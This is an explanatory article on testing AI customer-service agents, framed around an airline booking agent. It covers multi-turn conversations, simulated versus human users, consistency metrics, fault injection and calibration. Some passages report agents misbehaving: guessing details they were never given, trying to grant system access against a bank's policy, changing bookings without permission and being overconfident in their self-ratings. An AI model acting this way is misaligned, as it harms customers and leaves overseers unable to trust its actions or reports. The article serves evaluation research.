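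Questions also help more with some gaps in information than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answering agents' questions would raise their success rate by 15.3 points when the user's goal was unclear or incomplete. Agents were much worse at keeping to constraints when background information was missing than when it was ambiguous, and clarification would have reduced that difference by only 0.1 points, to 33.6, possibly because an agent has no reason to ask about a constraint it has never seen. The airline should therefore not rely on its agent to ask whether a passenger is travelling alone, but can make the booking tool require that information.

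### When a detail arrives late

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested models on requests that a user reveals bit by bit. They took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, function calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces. One arithmetic problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user reveals at most one piece per message, and the model is not told that more will follow.

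Laban and colleagues gave fifteen models instructions in three forms: complete, in pieces over several messages, and as a single list of the same pieces. Scores averaged 39% lower with the pieces spread over several messages than with the complete instruction. With the list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the new wording explains little of the loss. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower the scores of the two models tested for this.

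The researchers ran every conversation ten times to see whether models had become less able or less reliable. The 90th percentile score, their measure of ability, fell by 16%, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models often proposed a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and kept those assumptions after the user had supplied the real details.

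On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when the instructions came in pieces. The lower score rose to 65.3 when each message repeated everything the user had revealed so far, and to 76.6 when a final message restated the whole request. Laban and colleagues consider the final summary unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. A booking agent, however, could naturally summarize the request just before it charges the card.

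Newer models still have the problem. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported a new test by Laban's team in which the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python programming. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published results for five models on the same six kinds of task:

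| Model | Points lost when the request came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These are points on a scale of 100, not percentages of the original score, so they are not comparable with the 39% and 33%. Grok 4.5 did best on complete requests, but its score fell more than GPT-5.6 Luna's when the requests came in pieces, so a test with complete requests can rank the wrong model first. Neither follow-up covers GPT-6 Astra.

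Li and colleagues also tested whether models were misled by their own earlier replies. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write their last answers again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 50.9% of failures became successes, but 14.7% of successes became failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls, the task most like the airline's, and fell by 13.3 points on programming, where earlier drafts are probably useful. Some answers would have changed on a second try anyway, but in a control with one model, removing its replies still helped.

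Two other papers tested remedies. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), letting the model search for documents did not close the gap, partly because splitting a question over several messages leads the search to different documents. Training worked better in *Found in Conversation* (2026), which reports that five models recovered most of the loss after learning from their own answers to complete requests.

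These experiments leave out the worst outcome for the airline, which is an early mistake that can't be undone. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version of their paper that each conversation is scored by its best attempt, so a wrong early answer doesn't lower the score if a later one is right. But a booking agent that acts too early may cancel a seat that another passenger then takes. The tester should have the simulated passenger reveal the decisive detail at different points, such as in the third message or just before payment, and count every charge or cancellation the agent makes before then.

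### When people disagree about what matters

All of these tests depend on someone deciding which details should change the action. In *RoleConflictBench*, three people compared the urgency of 300 pairs of situations, and the majority matched the labels in 98% of cases. But they were told to disregard their own priorities, so they did not judge whether the more urgent situation should come first. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that in some cultures a duty to one's parents may legitimately outweigh a more urgent demand, and they do not treat departures from urgency as errors.

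Professional codes don't remove the problem, because the documents behind *ContextAdapt* come mainly from British, American and international bodies and conflict in places. For example, Britain's Royal College of Physicians rejects the idea that doctors have a "clinical autonomy" of their own. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left three scenarios on contested norms out of the scores and used them only to examine how models justify their answers and express uncertainty.

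Some disagreements about a test case can be resolved by adding a missing detail. Suppose the airline treats passengers under 12 as unaccompanied children, while a partner airline sets the limit at 15. Whether a 13-year-old may take a connection then depends on which airline operates the flight, so the tester only has to add the operator to the booking. Other disagreements reflect different views of what the agent should do. If a passenger asks the airline to waive a fee because of a funeral and the policy leaves this to staff, the customer relations team may want the agent to waive it, while the revenue team may want the agent to charge it.

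The tester can record each group's answer instead of taking a majority vote, which would produce only one score. For every pair, the record should show who considers the detail relevant, which rule or document they rely on, and which countries or routes it covers. Suppose the customer relations and revenue teams agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and the agent passes 76 of those (95%). In the other 20, customer relations wants the detail to change the action and revenue does not. If the agent makes the change that customer relations wants in 15 of them and keeps the action the same in 5, it scores 91% overall by customer relations' answers and 81% by revenue's.

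The airline also has to decide what the agent should do with disputed cases after launch. If it wants the agent to hand them to staff, the tester needs to count handovers as correct. If management later settles on a rule for funerals, the tester can rescore the stored runs under that rule without running the agent again.

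## Using simulated users in place of people

Testing how an agent handles a conversation requires someone to play the user. A fixed script doesn't work because the user's next message depends on what the agent has just asked or done. Hiring people for every run is slow and expensive, so most interactive tests, including *τ-bench*, use a language model instead. Two research teams have since replaced *τ-bench*'s simulated users with people to see how much the results change.

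### One conversation in τ-bench

The simulated passenger gets an instruction that the agent never sees. In one airline task from Yao and colleagues, the passenger is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and takes the cheapest option if there are several. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She wants to pay with two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular card. The instruction also tells the model playing her not to volunteer anything the agent doesn't ask about.

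The agent has a written policy and 13 tools. Six change the database, and the others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the passenger to staff. The policy allows one certificate per booking, gives gold members three free bags in economy, and requires the agent to list the details and get a "yes" before it changes anything. The passenger sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

Mia asks for a flight and, when prompted, gives her user number, the date and the cabin. The agent finds two direct flights, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., and she mentions only then that these are too early. The agent searches again and offers two one-stop routes, at $255 and $261. She picks the cheaper one and asks to use both certificates. The agent explains the limit, and she agrees to pay $250 by certificate and $5 by card. Once the booking is in the database, the model playing Mia sends a stop marker,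 which ends the conversation and starts the grading.

The agent passed, but it never asked how many bags the passenger had. It wrote three on the summary because that was her free allowance. The number happened to match the hidden instruction, and she approved it. If she had had one bag and skimmed the summary, the same guess would have produced a wrong booking.

A conversation can also fail because of the simulated customer's instructions. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations from the retail half of the test and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in those instructions.

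### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports running the full *τ-bench* protocol with people. The researchers recruited 451 participants in the United States to read the hidden instructions and play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

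To compare the models with people, they built an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts. Four of them describe behaviour, using simple counts such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. With M as the simulator's value for a count and H as the human value:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The score for that part is the average of the counts of each type.

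The fifth part is based on calibration error, which measures how far the agent's success rates with simulated users are from its success rates with people. The researchers sort the tasks into levels of difficulty. If h_i and s_i are the success rates with people and with the simulator at level i, and w_i is the share of tasks at that level, then

calibration error = w_1 × |h_1 − s_1| + w_2 × |h_2 − s_2| + … + w_k × |h_k − s_k|

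The index uses 100 minus this error in percentage points. The sixth part compares the ratings that people and models gave the agent in a survey after the conversation.

| Part of the index | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
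| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Whole index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Stronger models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The study did not include the strongest current models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". Simulators tended to give more information at the start than people did, and to stay agreeable when things went wrong. After the agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

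The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models simulating users than with people. Some of *τ-bench*'s answer keys are wrong, but the same keys were used for both. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary politeness and openness separately, so it doesn't show which of them raises the success rate.

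The index as a whole can mislead a tester who wants to predict success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people, but it ranked fourth from the bottom on the index because it didn't write like a customer. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth from the top with an error of 17.2 points. The airline should choose its simulator by calibration error and use the behavioural scores to find the source of the error.

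### Opposite errors on hard and moderate tasks

Two months earlier, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had published a smaller experiment with a wider range of people. They used GPT-4o as the agent on 18 retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and took three tasks from each of six success levels, from no successes to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four tasks.

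The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with participants in the United States. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks was 50%, so the overall gap was under 5 points. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in the overall rates. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks that always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

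Some of this pattern probably comes from how the study chose its tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to label a task as hard and to set its simulated success rate, so the agent's true success rate with simulated customers was probably above 0% on some of the "0%" tasks. In a later run with a slightly different prompt for the simulator, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. A tester can avoid this problem by sorting tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another.

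The differences between groups of people do not depend on those labels, because every group drew on the same tasks:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

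The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't show how much of the gap is due to dialect. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

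Conversations with people and with simulators also failed in different ways. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping customers who misread a question or forget half of their request.

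### Comparing the two studies

Seshadri et al. and Zhou, Sun et al. both found that simulated customers are too polite and that success rates with them are a poor substitute for success rates with people. Seshadri et al. found that people and GPT-4o wrote about the same number of words per message, but Zhou, Sun et al. describe simulators as too wordy.

The success rates of 45.2% and 63.6% are not comparable, because the agents and tasks were different. The calibration errors are somewhat easier to compare, since GPT-4o played the customer in both experiments. Its error was 15.1 points in *Lost in Simulation* and 9.6 in the larger study. Groups of people in the larger study differed from one another by 8.1 points, so by this measure GPT-4o was only slightly worse a substitute than another group of people would have been. *Lost in Simulation* did not compare groups of people with each other,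 so some of its 15.1 points may be ordinary variation between people.

Neither experiment involved real customers. The participants were acting out someone else's problem and had no money at stake, which may have made them more patient or less careful than a passenger stranded at an airport.

### The case for simulators

Simulated customers are cheap. Yao and colleagues paid $0.23 per retail task to simulate them in 2024, so 500 conversations would have cost $115. Seshadri and colleagues expected their human participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, 500 conversations would take about 80 hours of participants' time.

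Simulated users are cheap enough to make repeated testing practical. To find faulty tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 retail tasks at least 40 times, which would have taken people more than 700 hours. The airline can rerun its whole test overnight after every change to the prompt. It can also test rare cases in bulk. A simulator can play the customer in all 40 tasks about unaccompanied children in an afternoon, each time withholding the child's age until just before payment.

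The evidence is mixed on whether a simulator's bias affects every agent alike, which would leave their ranking unchanged. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, ranked nine agents by how satisfied real users seemed in their conversations, then by how satisfied each of six simulators seemed. The best simulator's ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the real users' ranking, based on how many pairs of agents were in the same order. That means it put about 6 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. Another simulator, with a correlation of 0.44, got about 10 wrong. The agents built things such as web apps and designs, so the figures may be different for customer service, but they are a reason to check close results with real users.

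### Making simulators more realistic

Prompting is the easiest remedy, but it has worked poorly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But it then sounded uncertain twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues limited politeness in the simulator's prompt, which reduced the calibration error by 6.2 points for Indian participants but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city made results 7.9 points better for India and 8.6 points worse for Kenya.

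Other teams have trained models on text written by people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of simulated environments by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that UserLM learned to produce the user's side of a conversation from 384,000 existing chats. It scored only 62.0 on the 100-point index, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent did worse with UserLM and three other specialised simulators than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

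Simulated users write more convincingly when they are trained on conversations from the same line of work. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on nearly 88,000 support chats from a telecoms company. Sixteen volunteers then compared pairs of conversations for realism. On a chess-style rating scale, real chats scored 1,111, the best trained model 1,103 and GPT-4o mini without this training 845. A program trained to tell simulated chats from real ones still identified the best model's conversations with 97.7% accuracy, so they differed from real chats in ways the volunteers missed. The model also wrote both the customer's and the assistant's messages in these conversations, so the study doesn't show whether testing an agent against it would predict the agent's success with real customers.

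A simulator can be useful for training agents but poor for testing them. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better with nine other simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5. But when Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators against real sessions, the MIMESIS simulator came last overall, and its ranking of agents agreed least with the ranking from real users.

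### Calibrating a simulator for the airline

Since no available simulator can be trusted without a check, the airline should measure its own against people. The tester picks tasks that cover each kind of request and recruits participants who resemble the airline's passengers in age, language and dialect. They use the same chat window and the same release of the agent as the simulator does. Suppose 400 people make ordinary changes and another 400 deal with a cancelled flight, which takes about 125 hours of their time in all:

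| Kind of request | Share of live requests | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 80% | 98% | 95% | +3 |
| After a cancelled flight | 20% | 85% | 91% | −6 |
| Overall | 100% | 95.4% | 94.2% | +1.2 |

The simulated score meets the airline's 95% limit, but the human score does not. With 800 conversations, the human score has a margin of roughly 2 points either way, so the agent may still meet the limit, but the simulated score can't justify a launch by itself. The calibration error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 6, or 3.6 points, three times the overall gap. The tester should publish the whole table with the score and compare two random halves of the human sample, because even a perfect simulator would show some error against a limited number of people.

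If the tester uses these conversations to improve the simulator's prompt, the next check needs different people. Otherwise the simulator may match only the 800 participants.

The tester should also repeat the simulated runs with several models playing the passenger. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer on the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the airline's decision would change depending on which model plays the passenger, the airline needs more evidence from people. Agreement among the models is reassuring but doesn't replace the human sample, because the models may all be too cooperative in the same way.

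The tester needs to recalibrate when either model changes. If the provider updates the model that plays the passenger, the human conversations are still valid and the tester only has to repeat the simulated ones. If the agent changes, the tester also needs new conversations with people, because the agent's questions and mistakes affect what they write. Zhou, Sun and colleagues replaced the agent, GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3.1 Pro but kept the human results from GPT-5.2. The calibration error of one simulator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 33.9 points to 10.5, although the simulator had not changed.

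## Measuring consistency across runs, wordings and faults

The airline's agent can rebook a passenger correctly on Monday and get the same request wrong on Tuesday, even though neither the agent nor the booking has changed. An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may always fail on the same tenth of requests, or it may fail on any request one time in ten.

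### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, but two runs of the same prompt often differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a total depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks.

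One different word often does no harm in a single answer, but in an agent's run it may change the first flight search, and every later step then depends on different results. A simulated passenger adds more variation because it generates new wording for each reply.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be chance if the developers ran each version only once.

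Reporting the best of several runs makes the problem worse. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs will be about 1.7 points above the agent's true average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing a run after seeing the results. It also describes a comparison where one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, partly because of a lead of 0.300 on a single task. Nobody had repeated the run to see whether the lead would recur.

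### At least one success or every success

Two measures describe what happens over repeated attempts. If p is the agent's chance of completing a task and the attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The first is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second is the chance that all k succeed. The tester calculates them for each task and then averages over the tasks. Here are three agents that each complete 90% of attempts overall:

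| Chance of success on each task | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | almost 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | almost 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9^8, and the 58% is the average of 1 and 0.8^8. Raising the overall average to the eighth power would give 43% for all three agents, so a tester cannot work out pass^8 from the average alone.

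Which measure to use depends on whether someone can check the attempts before they take effect. A programmer who asks for eight versions of a function can test them all and keep one that works, so the useful measure is pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight works. An airline that uses a model to book flights can't choose among attempts this way, because each one charges a passenger's card. It needs pass^8, the chance that eight passengers with the same request all get the right booking.

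The tester has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. The estimate of pass@2 is 100%, because every pair contains at least one success. A simpler method, the plug-in estimate, raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.8², or 64%, for pass^2. This estimate is too high on average, and the error can be large when k is close to n. For a task with 19 successes in 20 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is 0%, while the plug-in estimate is 36%.

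### 507 business tasks, 20 times each

ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, applies these measures to tasks much like the airline's. In one task from *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent must add the request to the booking and close the support ticket.

The benchmark has 507 such tasks at five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. The companies' records are invented, but the tasks follow patterns from confidential business cases. As in *τ-bench*, a simulated user answers the agent's questions, and the final database must match the expected one. In 30 tasks, the agent's closing message must also meet a stated requirement, such as not revealing confidential information.

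Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on every task 20 times. The last two columns below come from their counts of tasks that never and always succeeded, because most of the pass^20 figures they publish are the higher plug-in estimates:

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks completed at least once in 20 runs | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
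| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by only about one point, but Kimi-K3 is less consistent. Astra completed 231 tasks every time, failed 147 every time and had mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 completed 68 every time, failed 31 every time and had mixed results on 408. A company could find out which kinds of task Astra always fails and give those to staff, but it would have to check nearly all of Kimi-K3's work.

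Most of the models behind these figures ran at medium reasoning effort with a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, and they may do better with more reasoning effort or a higher limit. The simulated user's wording also varied between runs, so some of the inconsistency may come from the conversation rather than the agent. Li and colleagues also counted API errors and other technical breakdowns as failures. If these affected 1% of runs at random, an agent that otherwise never failed would still fail at least once on 18% of tasks.

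### More runs or more tasks

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, each run once, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The agent's true success rate on all tasks of this kind probably lies within about eight points of 80%. Running the same tasks again narrows that range, but only up to a point. Li and colleagues give the reason in a formula for the variance of the score:

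variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks

Repeating a task reduces only the second term. The first reflects the luck of having picked these tasks and not others, and only new tasks reduce it. Suppose the agent always completes half of all tasks and has a 60% chance on the rest, which makes 80% on average:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin either way (points) |
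|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 3.9 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 |

Running 400 tasks once gives a better estimate than running 100 tasks 20 times, and it takes a fifth as many runs. Repeating tasks also added little precision in the ThinkingBox results. Claude Opus 5's score had a margin of error of 3.7 points after 20 runs of each of the 507 tasks, compared with the roughly 4.1 points it would have had after a single run.

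Measuring pass^k still requires repeated runs. They also help when comparing two versions of an agent on the same tasks, where much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. The 2.2 to 6.0 point variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found was on a fixed set of tasks, so more runs would average it out. They recommend calculating in advance how many runs are needed to detect the improvement the developers expect.

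The airline can estimate the overall success rate by running 280 different requests once, and pass^8 by running 50 of them seven more times. The 630 runs would cost about $280 at the median price for the *τ-bench* airline tasks.

### Four dimensions of reliability

The airline can learn only part of what it needs to know by repeating the same request under the same conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

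Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew four dimensions of reliability from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, which they call a working set because the field has no agreed definition of failure for agents. The task is easier for a single company such as the airline, whose written claim already defines what counts as a failure and under which conditions.

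The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and *τ-bench*. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks from *τ-bench* because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24. Every agent did each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with faults injected into tool calls at a rate of 0.2, and with changed data formats.

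### Consistency

For outcome consistency, let p_t be the share of runs in which the agent completes task t:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × p_t − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With five runs, four successes give a score of 0.36 and three give 0.04. The three agents with a 90% average success rate have true values of 0.64, 0.68 and 1, in the order of the table above. An agent that never completes a task also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate.

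Five runs also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent whose results were coin tosses should score 0, but it couldn't succeed in exactly half of five runs, and its score would average 0.2.

Two further metrics compare the agent's actions from run to run. One measures how often it uses each type of action, and the other measures the order. The agents were much more consistent in the types of action they used than in the order. Variation in order may not matter to a passenger, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. A last metric measures variation in cost, time and the number of calls, which was especially large on GAIA.

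Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Part of the explanation may be that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which raises their consistency scores.

### Rewording the request

Prompt robustness compares the agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions with its accuracy on the originals:

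prompt robustness = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with original wording, 1)

If the airline's agent completes 90% of requests as first written and 81% of the paraphrased ones, it scores 0.9. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better on paraphrases. The cap also lowers scores slightly, because chance can reduce the ratio but can't raise it above 1.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a request for the city's population ending in "latest census pls". In the *τ-bench* tasks, the simulated customer kept this style for the rest of the conversation.

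Sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models and persisted in some recent ones. Most leading models lost little accuracy on *τ-bench*, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. According to the researchers, a customer-service task allows only a few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same result, whereas on the open web it can send the agent on an entirely different search.

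Some of the lost accuracy may come from the paraphrases themselves. The published procedure removes those shorter than ten characters but describes no check that the rest kept every detail. If a paraphrase leaves out the travel date, the agent's failure doesn't measure its tolerance for typos. An employee at the airline should therefore compare each paraphrase with the original before the test. The tester should also report how many requests the agent handles correctly in all their wordings, because an average can be high even if a few phrasings always fail.

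### Injecting faults

The fault test imitates the failures of ordinary software. Of the faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% are server errors, 20% are rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), 15% are failed connections, and 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses. A separate test changes formats but not the content. For example, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM.

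Most models scored close to the maximum on both the fault and format-change tests. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures but have trouble with rephrased requests. They caution that these two tests cover only some of what happens in practice.

The fault test may also be easier than the rate of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects faults also retries each failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases. A lasting fault therefore reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls, and a run with ten calls has an 81% chance of containing none.

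In ThinkingBox, on average across 14 models, about 80% of failed runs contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. In one failed run, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asked for permission to make changes. The bank's policy required a new access request, but the agent tried to grant the access directly, and the tool rejected the call because the employee already had an account. Retrying doesn't fix an error like this, so the agent has to work out why the call failed and try a different approach.

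Li and colleagues put each failed run into one category and checked for tool errors first, so a run with a tool error and other problems was counted only as a tool error. The 80% therefore doesn't establish that tool errors caused the failures, but it is still a reason to test rejected calls as well as random outages.

The airline should also test for a fault that the published test leaves out. In the pseudocode, a call that fails permanently never reaches the tool, so repeating it is safe. A real payment can time out after the bank has taken the money. The tester can reproduce this by letting the charge go through and then withholding the confirmation. An agent that retries without first looking up the payment will charge the passenger twice. The tester should also record how many faults reached the agent.

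### Knowing when it has failed

Predictability concerns whether the agent can tell its successes from its failures. After each task, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those ratings match actual success rates, for example whether the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates 80. Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. The Brier score combines the two and is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

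An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its ratings to decide which bookings to check. Suppose 60 of the day's 2,000 changes are wrong and staff can review 100. They would find about three of the errors by choosing at random, but all 60 by starting with the changes the agent is least sure of, if its ranking is perfect.

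Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on *τ-bench*, the detailed results show severe overconfidence across the models, with modest improvement in the newer Claude models. For most models, accepting only high-confidence answers was no better than accepting answers at random. The airline should not use its agent's confidence ratings to choose which changes staff review unless its own test shows that the ratings work.

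Faulty tasks can distort these metrics too. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is right and confident looks overconfident. Calibration was better on the 26 airline tasks the researchers kept than on the full set of 50.

### How bad the failures are

For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or failing to verify a customer's identity. Each run with a violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its most serious one, and

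safety = 1 − share of runs with a violation × average weight of those runs

An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. An airline would be unlikely to treat these agents as equal, so it should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe harm.

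The most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. These results depend on the judgement of one language model, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Small gains in 24 months

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, it rose only slightly, while accuracy rose steadily. The score improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability also improved more slowly than their accuracy.

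The study uses two benchmarks with one harness each, and a different harness could give different results. With only 26 tasks on *τ-bench*, an 80% success rate from a single run has a margin of about 15 points either way, so small differences between models mean little. Running agents at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise their accuracy. The 15 models do not include the latest generation, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose ThinkingBox results were unusually consistent for its average score.

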